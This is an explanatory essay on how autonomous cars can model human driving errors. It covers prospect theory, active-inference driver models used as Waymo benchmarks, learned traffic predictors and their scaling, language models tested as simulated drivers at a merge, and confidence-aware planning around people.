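Two drivers who collide at a merge may each have misjudged the other. People also misjudge simpler risks, such as the chance that a light is about to turn red. If many people err in the same direction, a planner can predict the error, provided its model includes the choices that tend to produce it.

### A certain $100 or a probable $130

Suppose someone can take $100 for certain or an 80% chance of $130. The gamble pays $104 on average, but people tend to take the $100. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) explains such choices with *cumulative prospect theory*, in which people distort both the size of an outcome and its probability.

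The *value function* gives the subjective worth of an outcome *x*. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often their present position:

*v*(*x*) = *x*^α for a gain, and *v*(*x*) = −λ(−*x*)^β for a loss.

When α is below 1, a second $100 gain adds less value than the first. Likewise, when β is below 1, a second $100 loss subtracts less value than the first. When λ is above 1, people feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain.

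The *weighting function* replaces the probability *p* of a gain with

*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ).

The formula for losses is the same, with δ in place of γ. When γ and δ are below 1, people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. In gambles with several possible gains, the theory applies the function to the chance of doing at least as well as each outcome, which is why it is called cumulative.

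Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates were 0.88 for α and β, 2.25 for λ, 0.61 for γ and 0.69 for δ. With these numbers, the certain $100 has a value of

100^0.88 ≈ 57.5.

The 80% chance counts as only about 61%, so the gamble has a value of

0.607 × 130^0.88 ≈ 0.607 × 72.5 ≈ 44.

Nearly all of the gap comes from the probability weighting. If the true 80% were used, the gamble would score 58.0 and narrowly beat the certain sum. With the weighting, the chance of winning would have to be about 95% for the gamble to match the certain sum.

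Kwon and colleagues' risk-aware model uses these distorted values in the noisy-rational formula instead of the average rewards. With a rationality coefficient of 0.1, the noisy-rational model predicts that 40% of people will take the $100, while the risk-aware model predicts 79%.

### Likely losses and unlikely ones

Tversky and Kahneman got their estimates from 25 graduate students, who made repeated choices between gambles and certain amounts. From these choices they worked out the certain amount that each student treated as equal to each gamble. The medians for gambles on $100 were:

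| | 5% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Winning $100 | $14 (average result $5) | $78 (average result $95) |
| Losing $100 | −$8 (average result −$5) | −$84 (average result −$95) |

The students overvalued an unlikely win and undervalued a likely one. With losses the pattern reversed, so they would pay extra to avoid a small chance of losing but gamble to escape an almost certain loss. Of the 25 students, 22 behaved this way in all four cases.

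The same driver can therefore be too cautious at one light and too bold at another. Suppose that running a red light brings a $500 ticket, and that stopping makes the driver late, which also brings a fee. If the chance of the light turning red is 5%, going costs $25 on average, but under the 1992 estimates the driver dislikes that risk as much as a certain loss of about $41. A driver facing a $30 late fee will therefore stop, although going would cost less on average. If the chance is 95%, going costs $475 on average, but the driver dislikes it only as much as a certain loss of $416. A driver facing a $450 late fee will therefore go, although stopping would cost less.

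That last prediction depends on the reference point. If the driver already counts the $450 as lost, stopping changes nothing, while going offers a 5% chance of saving $450 and a 95% chance of losing another $50. The theory then predicts that the driver will stop. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that no formal theory explains how people frame a choice, so a modeller has to guess the reference point.

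The theory is also weakest for crashes, the outcome that matters most on the road. The weighting function fits well for probabilities between 5% and 95%, but the chance of a crash at a junction is normally far below 5%, and people may greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them altogether. A car also cannot learn much from seeing a driver behave cautiously once, because the students' risk aversion in one kind of gamble did not carry over to another.

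### The yellow-light survey

Kwon and colleagues asked 30 people online to imagine that they were returning a rental car and had reached a yellow light. They would get a $500 ticket if they ran a red light, but stopping would make them late, which also carried a fine. The chance of the light turning red was 5% in some questions and 95% in others. Some questions gave the probability, some included the fact that the light had turned red for 19 of the previous 380 cars, and some gave no figure. In half of the survey, people had eight seconds to answer each question.

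Most people chose to stop in every version. Stopping was the better choice at 95%, but going was better on average at 5%, so the majority erred towards caution in that case. When one option was much better than the other, 93% of answers were optimal, which suggests that the bias matters mainly in close decisions.

Kwon and colleagues open with a driver who makes the opposite mistake and races to beat the light. They studied such drivers only in simulation, using invented data in which drivers accelerated despite a 95% chance of a red light. Only the risk-aware model, not the noisy-rational one, could match this data. This shows that the model can represent aggressive drivers, but not that real ones behave as it predicts.

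The researchers scored the models on the survey answers by *KL divergence*, which measures how far the predicted shares of people stopping and going are from the actual shares. They reported its logarithm, and lower is better. The risk-aware model averaged −5.7 and the noisy-rational model −3.3. If these are natural logarithms, the typical divergences were about 0.003 and 0.04. For scale, a model that predicts an even split has a divergence of 0.003 when 54% of people choose one option, and 0.04 when 64% do. The risk-aware model's advantage came from the questions with a 5% chance of red, while the two models did about equally well at 95%.

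Better predictions of this kind may not change what the car does. With the rewards in the left-turn example, the car should turn only if fewer than 1 in 101 drivers would go. Even when one option was much better, people in the survey rejected it in 7% of their answers, so a car that expected drivers to behave like them would wait under either model.

### Stable and unstable towers

In the cup-stacking studies, the stable tower earned 20 points for certain. The unstable one earned 105 points but collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 on average. Fifty people chose between them online, after watching videos in which all five stable towers and one of five unstable towers stayed up. The risk-aware model scored −8.7 and the noisy-rational model −1.3, where lower is better. The noisy-rational model's best possible prediction was an even split, which would score about −1.3 if 85% of people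 chose the stable tower.

Ten people then built towers with a real robot arm. After ten practice rounds, each person worked once with each model's robot, and they built the stable tower 75% of the time. They finished sooner with the risk-aware robot, whose arm travelled less far because it got in their way less. The difference in distance is borderline, since its *t* value of 2.24 is just under the usual two-sided threshold of 2.26 for ten people. The study shows that correct predictions make a robot more useful, but not that the robot needs prospect theory, because a robot that assumed everybody would build the stable tower would have performed about as well.

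### Six parameters against one

The risk-aware model has five parameters to estimate besides the rationality coefficient. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the larger model could *overfit*, or match the answers it was trained on but fail to predict new ones.

Both models appear to have been scored on the same answers they were fitted to, in the survey and in the online tower study. In the tower study, the only number to match was the share of people who chose the stable tower, and a model with six adjustable parameters can match any single share almost exactly. The reported significance doesn't resolve this problem, because the tests seem to compare 30 sampled sets of parameters, not people. The online tower study had 50 participants, but its test has 29 degrees of freedom, which is the number for 30 pairs.

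With Tversky and Kahneman's published parameter estimates, the risk-aware model wrongly predicts that people will choose the unstable tower. It values 20 certain points at 14.0 and a 20% chance of 105 points at 15.7, because people overweight a probability as small as 20%. The model predicted the stable tower only after Kwon and colleagues re-estimated its parameters from people's choices. A robot using the published estimates would therefore have reached for the wrong cup, as the noisy-rational robot did.

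The paper's appendix has better evidence, from a smaller test in which 17 people played two maze games. Players had a 95% chance of being in one version of the maze and a 5% chance of being in another, with different rewards. The researchers fitted the models to each person's moves in one game and tested them on the other. The risk-aware model predicted the new moves better overall (p < .05). Twelve people chose a 5% chance of 25 points over a guaranteed 2, although the gamble was worth only 1.25 on average. Fifteen gave up a path with a higher average reward because it carried a 5% chance of losing 10 points. Both choices fit the pattern Tversky and Kahneman found for small probabilities.

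### Noticing danger late

Prospect theory describes how people weigh risks they know about, so it does not apply to a driver who hasn't yet noticed that the car in front is braking.

Drivers have to judge another car's distance and speed from the size of its image and how quickly the image grows, which psychologists call *looming*. If a driver is closing at 5 metres per second on a car 1.8 metres wide, the image grows by about 0.14 degrees per second at a distance of 60 metres and four times as fast at 30 metres. People don't notice growth below some rate, so they systematically miss small differences in speed at long range.

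Drivers also take time to respond to what they do notice. This delay is hard to measure in real traffic because it is often unclear when it begins. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) describes a proposal by Engström and colleagues to measure it from when the evidence first contradicts what the driver expected. In their account, the driver responds once enough surprising evidence has built up.

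### A model of a driver in an emergency

*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues at Delft University of Technology and Waymo, 2026) combines these limits in one model. *Active inference* is a theory from neuroscience that living things act to keep observing what they expect and prefer. For a driver, this means making progress and staying in lane without crashing. The model scores each possible plan by its *expected free energy*, which is lower when the plan is likely to lead to preferred observations or provide useful information.

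At each time step, the simulated driver estimates the other car's position and speed from the size and growth of its image. The model then generates many paths that the other car might take. It gives more weight to paths that follow the rules of the road, since a driver who planned for every physically possible path would brake for many cars in the next lane. If the other car starts to break a rule, the model shifts weight towards paths that keep breaking it.

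The model next checks the driver's current plan against these paths. The worse the plan looks, the more *surprise* the model adds to a running total. The driver extends the current plan until the total reaches a threshold, then considers a limited number of new plans and picks the one with the lowest expected free energy. The driver carries out its first action, and the cycle starts again. Drivers in the merging model by Siebinga and colleagues likewise keep a plan until it is no longer good enough.

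In one simulated run, two cars were travelling at 15 metres per second, about 34 mph, with a gap of 1.5 seconds between them.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.8 s | The car in front starts to brake |
| 1.4 s | The driver behind perceives the braking |
| 2.0 s | Surprise reaches the threshold and the driver decides to brake |
| 2.2 s | The driver's foot has moved to the brake and the car starts to slow |

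The second car travelled 21 metres in the 1.4 seconds before it slowed. An autonomous car that brakes for a dog has to allow for a similar delay from the driver behind.

### Three tests

Schumann and colleagues compared the model with people in three kinds of emergency. For the one in which the car in front brakes, they compared 896 simulations with published figures on human response times and braking. The other human data came from driving simulators in Britain and Canada, with 21 to 26 people in each version of a scenario.

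| Emergency | What people did | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| The car in front brakes | Responded sooner when the gap was shorter and braked harder when a collision was closer | Showed the same pattern |
| An oncoming car cuts across at a sharp angle | Mostly steered towards the opposite lane | Did the same |
| An oncoming car heads straight for the driver | Mostly crashed | Crashed about 82% of the time |
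| An oncoming car enters only part of the lane | Mostly steered towards the shoulder | Did the same, but typically at least half a second later |
| A waiting car turns into the lane from the right | Mostly avoided it | Did the same |
| A moving car turns in from the right without stopping | Often crashed | Crashed slightly less often |

The researchers adjusted the model's parameters by hand to match people's behaviour with braking and oncoming cars, so the match in those cases is partly due to the tuning. They then used the same settings for cars turning in from the right, which is a much stronger test than scoring the model on the data it was fitted to. The model's median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of people's.

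The model's response times vary less than people's because every simulated driver has the same parameters. When the car from the right didn't stop, about 10% of the participants hit it without noticeably reacting, perhaps because they were distracted. The model doesn't include distracted drivers, although a planner must account for them. It also assumes that the other vehicle won't react to the driver, so it can't represent two drivers negotiating over who goes first.

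To find out which parts of their driver model mattered, Schumann and colleagues removed them one at a time. The simulated driver avoided every crash with the car that turned in without stopping when they removed either the gradual build-up of surprise or the random variation in the other car's predicted path. It avoided nearly all of these crashes when they removed the expectation that others follow the rules. Letting the driver consider ten times as many plans reduced crashes with the car heading straight on from about 82% to 52%.

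These limits can also help a driver. Without the build-up of surprise, the driver braked too early for the car that entered only part of the lane. The driver then came to a stop and could no longer steer out of its way. Swerving early can cause a crash if the oncoming car returns to its own lane. Drivers who expect others to follow the rules are usually right, but they react predictably late when someone breaks them.

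Removing the search for useful information from the model changed almost nothing in these emergencies, although the search matters more when something blocks the driver's view. Schumann and colleagues acknowledge that without this search the model would resemble an ordinary planner that allows for uncertainty. The results therefore support the specific limits on perception and planning more than they support active inference as a general theory.

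### A benchmark for Waymo's cars

Waymo calls this model ReD, short for Reference Driver, and uses it to assess how well its own cars avoid crashes. Engineers can simulate this driver in a dangerous situation and compare the result with what a Waymo would do. The company's earlier model, NIEON, represents an unimpaired driver who is watching the conflict. NIEON mainly predicts when that driver would react, while ReD also predicts whether they would brake, swerve or do both.

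Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) used NIEON this way in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*. They reconstructed fatal crashes from a ten-year period in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated what would have happened if Waymo's software or NIEON had been driving the vehicle that had to respond to the danger.

| | Waymo's software | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes prevented, out of 16 | 12 | 10 |
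| Reduction in the risk of serious injury | 93% | 84% |

A difference of two crashes is too small to mean much by itself. The injury risk is more informative, because it was lower with Waymo's software than with NIEON in every case.

A driver model that works well as a benchmark can be dangerous when used to predict what people will do. Scanlon and colleagues point out that NIEON's perfectly attentive driver "does not exist in the human population", which makes it a demanding standard for a car to meet. But NIEON avoided 10 of the 16 crashes that real drivers had been in, so a car that used it to predict those drivers would have wrongly predicted that 10 of them would avoid crashing. To plan safely around people, a car also has to allow for tired and distracted drivers.

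A benchmark can also be too easy. The published version of ReD crashes about four times out of five when an oncoming car heads straight for it, so a Waymo car could do better than ReD there and still crash often. Four of the paper's seven authors work at Waymo, so the company helped design the standard by which it judges itself. Waymo has released the research code under a non-commercial licence, so outside researchers can examine the model.

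### Error or preference?

People who stop at a yellow light when the odds favour going may not be making a mistake. Kwon and colleagues counted only the fines, but some participants may have disliked breaking the law or thought about the other cars. In the tower studies, a person who liked certainty gave up an average of one point to get it. The researchers encouraged the laboratory participants to earn as many points as possible, but that doesn't rule out such a preference.

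Choosing a certain $100 over an 80% chance of $130 is not necessarily an error. If the value of money to someone grows with its square root, the $100 is worth 10 to them and the gamble is worth 0.8 × 11.4 ≈ 9.1. They take the $100 even though they weigh the probabilities correctly.

Inconsistent choices are better evidence of error. Tversky and Kahneman gave 156 money managers two pairs of bets on the next day's change in the Dow Jones share index. In the first pair, the managers could choose a certain $25,000 or a bet that paid $75,000 after a large rise, nothing after a moderate one and $25,000 otherwise. The second pair was the same, except that neither bet paid anything unless the index rose at least moderately. This removed $25,000 from both bets in the same circumstances, so it shouldn't have affected which one was better. But 53% of the managers took the certain money in the first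 pair and the chance of $75,000 in the second. The value they put on money can't explain this, and neither can fear of regret, because removing the same amount from both bets left the possible regrets unchanged.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that even inconsistent choices can't prove on their own that someone has made an error. It models a person as a reward function plus a decision procedure, which turns rewards into actions and includes the person's biases. Even if an observer knew what the person would do in every situation, any reward function could be paired with a decision procedure that produces that behaviour. The procedure can simply list what the person does, whatever the rewards.

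The same driver at a yellow light therefore has many explanations:

| What the driver wants | How the driver chooses |
|---|---|
| To avoid tickets and delays | Fairly well, but giving too much weight to small risks |
| To do exactly what they do | Perfectly |
| Nothing at all | By a fixed habit |
| Not to do what they do | By always picking the worst option |

With suitable details, all four explanations give the same predictions in every situation, so observation cannot separate them. Most people would dismiss the last three as absurd, but a preference for simple explanations does not rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. The absurd explanations are among the shortest possible, at least in any reasonable programming language, because they need little more than a description of the behaviour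 itself. A sensible explanation also has to specify which biases the person has and how strong each one is. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this probably makes it longer, but they present this as a conjecture.

An observer can check whether a driver still goes when there is no lorry behind. This can help to separate a bias from a preference, but only if the observer assumes that the lorry affects what the driver wants and not how the driver errs. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative* and show that an observer can't learn them from behaviour alone. People judge one another's mistakes fairly consistently, so they must share many of these assumptions, such as that drivers don't want to crash. Engineers have to build similar assumptions into a machine.

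Knowing how a person reached a decision may also help. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want his money and have concluded from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. These opposite motives lead to the same action. Observing the steps of her reasoning would reveal which motive she had, but only if the observer knew what each step represented, and nobody yet knows this for the human brain.

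A car waiting to turn left can use how often oncoming drivers go through a yellow light in that situation to predict what the next one will do, whatever the explanation for their behavior. The explanation matters when conditions change. If the fine for running a red light doubles, a driver who weighs the fine against a delay becomes more likely to stop, while one who acts from habit does not. For a machine that acts on someone's behalf, the explanation matters even when nothing changes. If a passenger would have stopped at a yellow light although going was better on average, the car can stop too, or it can treat stopping as a mistake and go. Recordings of the passenger's driving can't settle which is right.

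## Do models learned from driving data make these theories unnecessary?

A car can predict what the driver at the yellow light will do without explaining the driver's choice, and learned predictors do the same for traffic in general. Engineers train a neural network on recorded driving, and its forecasts include human mistakes because the recordings do. The engineers don't have to choose a rationality coefficient, a level 0 or a reference point.

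### From recordings to probabilities

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a predictor of this kind built at Waymo. It uses the shape of the road, the state of the traffic lights and the past five seconds of everyone's movements to predict how eight road users will move over the next 11 seconds.

The network repeatedly predicts each road user's next short movement, called a *motion token*, much as a language model predicts the next word. At each time step, it gives every possible token a probability for each road user. It draws one token for each at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the history and repeats, so each run produces one possible future. For some tests, Baniodeh and colleagues generated 64 futures and grouped them into 12 typical paths, each with its own probability.

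If the oncoming driver in the left-turn example goes in 8 of 64 futures, the predicted chance is 12.5%. But 64 futures are too few for a car whose threshold is 1 in 101. If the network gives the driver a 1% chance of going, the driver won't go in any of the futures in about half of all batches of 64.

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded movements as probable as possible. Researchers use the same maximum-likelihood method to estimate θ, but θ is one number. The networks in this study had between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, so they can learn different error rates for different circumstances. If drivers with a lorry close behind rarely stop at a yellow light, a network can learn that from enough examples, without anyone specifying what those drivers want.

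### Separate, joint and conditional predictions

Suppose that in recordings of two cars reaching a merge side by side, each car goes first half the time and they never collide. A network that predicts each car separately will correctly give each a 50% chance of going first. But a planner that treats these predictions as independent will calculate a 25% chance that both go first and collide. A joint predictor avoids this error by assigning probabilities to combinations of the two cars' movements.

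| Outcome | Separate predictions, combined | Joint prediction | Prediction if the left car goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left car goes first | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Right car goes first | 25% | 50% | 0% |
| Both go | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Both yield | 25% | 0% | 0% |

The last column is a *conditional* prediction. Like the prediction of a human response model, it depends on the car's plan. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) points out that a joint predictor that works step by step can make this kind of prediction if the engineer fixes one car's movements and lets the network generate everyone else's. *INTERACT* (2026) does this with an existing predictor, without retraining it.

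Most predictors still ignore the car's own plan, according to *INTERACT*, and this is one reason they have done little to help cars negotiate with other drivers. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) compares several planners in simulated merges. One that ignored its influence on other drivers was too cautious. Two others overestimated how likely an uncooperative driver was to yield and caused collisions.

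### What companies disclose

Waymo said in 2025 that it first trains large "teacher" networks, then trains smaller "student" networks to reproduce their results quickly enough to run in a car. Jones (2025) wrote in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* that the company had revealed "a little more" of its approach to safety, including how it predicts other road users.

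Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says the company replaced many specialised models with a few large ones so that data, "rather than brittle human priors", would determine what is relevant. Waymo still runs a separate check of each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws.

Waymo does not explain in either account whether its cars predict road users jointly, or whether the predictions change with each path the car considers. It gives no figures for how well its cars estimate the chance of a rare human error. The predictor that Baniodeh and colleagues studied can make joint predictions and could be adapted to make predictions conditional on the car's path, but they do not say that Waymo's taxis use it.

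Even less is known about Waymo's competitors. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing "end-to-end" networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Such a network may learn a lot about how people behave without producing a forecast that anyone can inspect. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems can't meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Waymo has a commercial interest in that argument, because stricter safety standards would favour the company with the longest record.

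### The case for scale

The strongest published evidence that data can replace theory comes from Waymo's researchers. Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 networks of different sizes on 447,000 hours of driving. As they increased the computing power *C* used for training, the prediction error fell roughly according to

*L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *L*∞,

where *a*, *b* and *L*∞ are constants fitted to the results and *b* is negative. Each time *C* doubles, the part of the error above *L*∞ shrinks by the same percentage. The researchers got this result with a simple network and almost no built-in assumptions about people.

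They then adapted the networks to drive a simulated car. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had in the recording. The number of failures also fell as training computation rose. This matters because earlier studies had often found that better forecasts didn't lead to better driving. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025), which used recordings released by Waymo, also found that larger networks predict traffic better when they have enough training data.

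Theories of human error have not shown similarly steady improvement. They also depend on assumptions that are hard to check, such as what a level-0 driver does. A network trained on enough recordings can learn from drivers who are distracted, impatient or following a local custom, even if no theory covers all three.

However, the failure count combines collisions with driving too slowly or too quickly, so it doesn't show how much safer the larger networks were. The simulated traffic mixed replayed recordings with agents trained to imitate people, so the test also depended on how realistic those agents were.

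The constant *L*∞ is the error that would remain no matter how much computing power the researchers used. Some of it may reflect real unpredictability in what people do, although Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that limited data and basic inputs matter more. A planner can handle unpredictable people if it has accurate probabilities for what they might do. At the left turn, though, it needs accurate estimates of probabilities around 1%.

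### Where recordings can mislead

Most recorded driving is uneventful. Baniodeh and colleagues acknowledge that common behaviour such as driving straight dominates their data. Training also gives little weight to the difference between a small risk and a very small one. Suppose 2% of oncoming drivers drive through a yellow light but a network predicts 0.5%, so the car turns when it should wait. The usual training measure penalises this error by about 0.013 per case. If 60% of drivers keep slightly left in their lane and the network predicts 50%, the penalty is about 0.020. Training therefore penalises the harmless error more, and drivers keeping to one side of a lane are also far more common in the data.

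*Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) describes a simulation in which a driver does something unusual. A car approaches an intersection at 21 metres per second while another driver, stopped in the right-hand lane, begins a U-turn. Trajectron++, an older learned predictor, predicts that the other driver will stay put or move off slowly. The car doesn't detect the danger until it is 10.5 metres from the stop line. Even at its maximum braking of 10 metres per second squared, it needs 22 metres to stop, so it ends up in the middle of the intersection and the two collide.

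A network can also mistake a correlation for a response. Suppose researchers record 1,000 encounters between a driver waiting to turn left and an oncoming driver who faces a yellow light. The oncoming driver stops in 881 of them and goes in 119. The waiting drivers watch whether the oncoming driver is stopping, so they turn in 800 of the 881 cases where the other driver stops and in 1 of the 119 where the other driver goes. The oncoming driver therefore goes in 1 of the 801 cases where someone turns, or 0.12%. A car that treated this low rate as an effect of turning would turn every time, including in front of the 119 drivers who go.

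A step-by-step predictor partly avoids this mistake because it can detect the oncoming car slowing before the turn begins. But the inputs in Baniodeh and colleagues' study describe road users only by their position, size, heading and velocity. If a waiting driver turned because the other driver waved or flashed their headlights, the inputs would not include that signal.

*Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, a 2026 review by Rahmani and colleagues, describes the same problem in simulators. Simulated drivers may behave realistically while the autonomous car follows its recorded path, but if the car does something else, they may fail to brake or may yield when a person would not. Waymo no longer relies on replayed traffic alone because that traffic is "completely indifferent to your actions". It also tests its cars with simulated traffic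 that reacts to them. But Waymo builds its driving software and simulator from the same underlying model, so a wrong assumption about how people respond could affect both the car and the test meant to catch the mistake.

Real driving can reveal such mistakes, but only if the recordings show people responding to the car as it drives now. Baniodeh and colleagues used only recordings in which a person was driving Waymo's car, so the people around it were responding to a human driver's choices. Waymo says it now has far more driverless miles than manual ones, which should help it learn how people treat its cars. If it then makes the cars more assertive, many of those recordings will show how people reacted to a less assertive car.

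### Two language models at a merge

General-purpose language models have learned about driving mainly from text rather than recordings of traffic. If they could imitate drivers, researchers could use them to test autonomous cars in simulation without building a new driver model for each situation. In *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior*, Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov (2026) tested whether two 2025 models, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, could do so.

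The simulations used the simplified merge from the experiment by Siebinga and colleagues, in which drivers control only their speed and neither has right of way. Two copies of the same model each controlled one car. Once a second, each copy received the cars' speeds and positions as text and returned a plan for the next four seconds, and the simulator carried out only the first second of that plan. Each copy was instructed, among other things, to avoid collisions, drive like a human and keep a conservative distance. Each model was tested on 110 merges, ten for each of the 11 combinations of starting conditions that the human drivers had faced.

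| | People | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merges ending in a collision | 2.83% | 0% | 25.45% |
| Average gap at the merge | 3.85 m | 9.28 m | 3.84 m |
| Average deviation from starting speed | 0.66 m/s | 1.34 m/s | 0.70 m/s |
| Merges where both drivers clearly changed speed | 53.0% | 94.5% | 42.7% |

Gemini's average gap was within a centimetre of the human average, but Gemini collided nine times as often. The averages exclude merges that ended in a collision. The percentages work out to 28 collisions in 990 merges for people and 28 in 110 for Gemini. Counting each collision as a gap of zero would lower the human average only to 3.74 metres, but Gemini's to 2.86.

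A driver model can therefore match the human average without behaving like people, and it may differ from them in the cases that matter for safety. o3 is unrealistic in the opposite way. Drivers like o3 would almost always give an autonomous car plenty of room, so testing the car among them could miss a fault that causes crashes with real people.

The models also differed from people in who went first. Like people, o3 and Gemini usually let the car that was on course to arrive first go ahead. But when the lead in arrival time was the same, people tended to let the slower car go first, presumably because it had started out in front. Relative speed had no clear effect on o3, and Gemini tended to let the faster car go first.

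Changing the models' input affected the results in ways that would be hard to predict. When Mohammad and colleagues removed the instruction to drive like a human, Gemini's collision rate fell to 14.55%. When they removed o3's previous plan from its input, the model began to respond to relative speed as people do, but its average gap grew to 10.63 metres. With so few merges, some of these differences may be due to chance.

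The test involved no steering, and each model was paired only with a copy of itself, so it can't show how either would merge with a person. Newer models may also do better. But the problem with averages also arises outside language models. *Beyond RMSE* (2022) examined three predictors trained on motorway traffic, whose average errors differed. All three reproduced the basic pattern of merging, but they struggled to varying degrees with subtler behaviour, such as changing lanes to make room for someone else.

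### Adding psychology to learned models

Rahmani and colleagues argue for combining learned models with theories of how people think. They overstate the case when they say that purely data-driven models can't predict the errors behind most crashes, such as inattention and misjudgement. A network trained on distracted drivers can learn how often they brake late. But it can't easily predict what would happen if twice as many drivers were distracted, unless the data identifies which ones were.

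A psychological model can have separate settings for reaction time, attention and tolerance of risk. An engineer can then test a car against a simulated driver who is inattentive and reacts slowly, without first recording such a driver in every situation. Rahmani and colleagues also expect psychological models to work better than learned ones in new kinds of encounters between people and autonomous cars, since human perception and reaction times should stay much the same when traffic changes. This is plausible, but a psychological theory can also be wrong about a new situation.

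*Drift-diffusion* models are an example of what psychology could add. In these models, noisy evidence builds up to a threshold, much as surprise does in the model by Schumann and colleagues. This process produces many ordinary reaction times and a few very late ones. Suppose drivers take one second to respond on average, with a standard deviation of half a second. In a simple version of the model with one threshold, about 1 driver in 200 takes longer than three seconds. A bell curve with the same average and spread would give about 1 in 30,000. According to the review, Markkula and colleagues found that a model of this type matched the whole range of people's response times, not just the average, when they chose gaps in traffic.

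Researchers can combine the two approaches in several ways. They can design a layer of a neural network to model the gradual gathering of evidence and let training set its details. They can add examples of rare errors, generated by a psychological model, to the recordings. They can also train a network to predict where drivers look and give more weight to what drivers are likely to notice.

Similar combinations already work with simpler theories. Mo and colleagues built standard equations for how one car follows another into a neural network, which predicted driving better than the equations or an ordinary network alone. The advantage was greatest when training data was scarce, so it may be much smaller for a company with hundreds of thousands of hours of recordings. It might still matter for dangerous errors, which are rare even in that much data.

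Waymo trains its predictors on data but uses a psychological model, ReD, as its benchmark driver. The company has not said whether its cars use anything like ReD to predict other drivers.

The main obstacle to hybrids is measuring their psychological settings. Rahmani and colleagues note that researchers usually estimate these from small laboratory experiments, and that detailed models of thinking often require hand-written rules and simplified surroundings. They suggest estimating the settings from large collections of ordinary driving data, some of which now include eye tracking. But those collections will contain few dangerous errors, so a hybrid would have to use common behaviour, such as slightly late braking, to estimate how often drivers brake far too late. A purely learned network would have to make the same estimate without a theory to guide it.

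## How should a car plan when its model of people may be wrong?

Any model of people will sometimes be wrong, whether it comes from a theory or from recorded traffic. A car can watch for signs that its predictions are failing and become more careful when it sees them. It can also ignore its predictions and prepare for anything other drivers could physically do. Most practical proposals fall between the two.

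### Updating θ while watching a driver

Engineers often fix θ, the rationality coefficient in the noisy-rational model, before the car sets off. A *confidence-aware* planner instead assigns a probability to each possible value of θ and updates these probabilities after observing a person's actions. It uses Bayes' rule, which multiplies the probability of each value by the probability of the observed action under that value, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

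Suppose that θ is either 1 or 3 for the oncoming driver in the left-turn example, and that the car considers the two equally likely. A driver with θ = 1 goes 11.9% of the time and one with θ = 3 goes 0.25% of the time. The car therefore starts with a predicted chance of about 6% and waits. If it sees the driver go once, which is the poor choice, the probability that θ = 1 rises to

0.119 / (0.119 + 0.0025) ≈ 98%.

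A good choice is much weaker evidence than a poor one, because a driver with either value of θ usually stops. Seeing the driver stop once lowers the probability that θ = 1 only from 50% to 47%. If the choices are independent, the car has to see 22 good ones in a row before the predicted chance that the driver goes falls below 1 in 101 and turning becomes worthwhile. If the driver has already made one poor choice, the car has to see 53 good ones.

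No car will see a stranger make 22 separate decisions at yellow lights. A planner can get more evidence by treating each small movement as a choice, which at ten measurements a second gives it 22 choices in just over two seconds. But the choices aren't independent. A driver looking at a phone may hold a steady speed through all 22, so a planner that counts each one as new evidence will become confident too soon.

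The car also learns little from easy decisions. If stopping were better by 5 instead of 2, even a driver with θ = 1 would stop more than 99% of the time, and the car would need about 400 good choices to become equally confident. A driver who behaves sensibly on an empty road may still act rashly when a yellow light is hard to judge.

### A drone and a coffee spill

In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) proposed treating θ as a measure of confidence in the model. A low value then means that the model explains the person's behaviour badly, not that the person is irrational. For example, a driver may have a good reason to go, such as a lorry close behind, that is missing from the car's model. The car's estimate of θ still falls, and the car rightly becomes less confident in its predictions.

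In one test of the idea, a small drone crosses a room where someone is walking. The drone's model assumes the person heads straight for a known goal and doesn't react to the drone. After each measurement, the drone updates its probabilities for about ten values of θ and predicts where the person might be at each future moment. It rejects any path on which the chance of a collision exceeds 1% at any moment.

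The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them with a simulated drone. They compared a drone that used the adaptive method with two that kept θ fixed, one at 10 (very confident) and one at 0.05 (very unsure). In one setting, people walked around a coffee spill that the drone didn't know about. The adaptive drone almost always kept a safe distance and reached its goal sooner than the other two, which came closer to the person. In another setting, people walked to two known goals and then back to their starting point, which the model didn't list as a goal. All three drones kept similar distances, but the adaptive one was several seconds faster. When the model was complete, all three did about equally well.

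Surprisingly, the drone with very uncertain predictions came closer to people than the adaptive one. This may be because uncertainty spreads the probability over many places. If a person is equally likely to be in any of 200 places, each has a probability of 0.5%, so a planner with a 1% limit would fly through any of them. Less certain predictions therefore don't always make a planner more careful.

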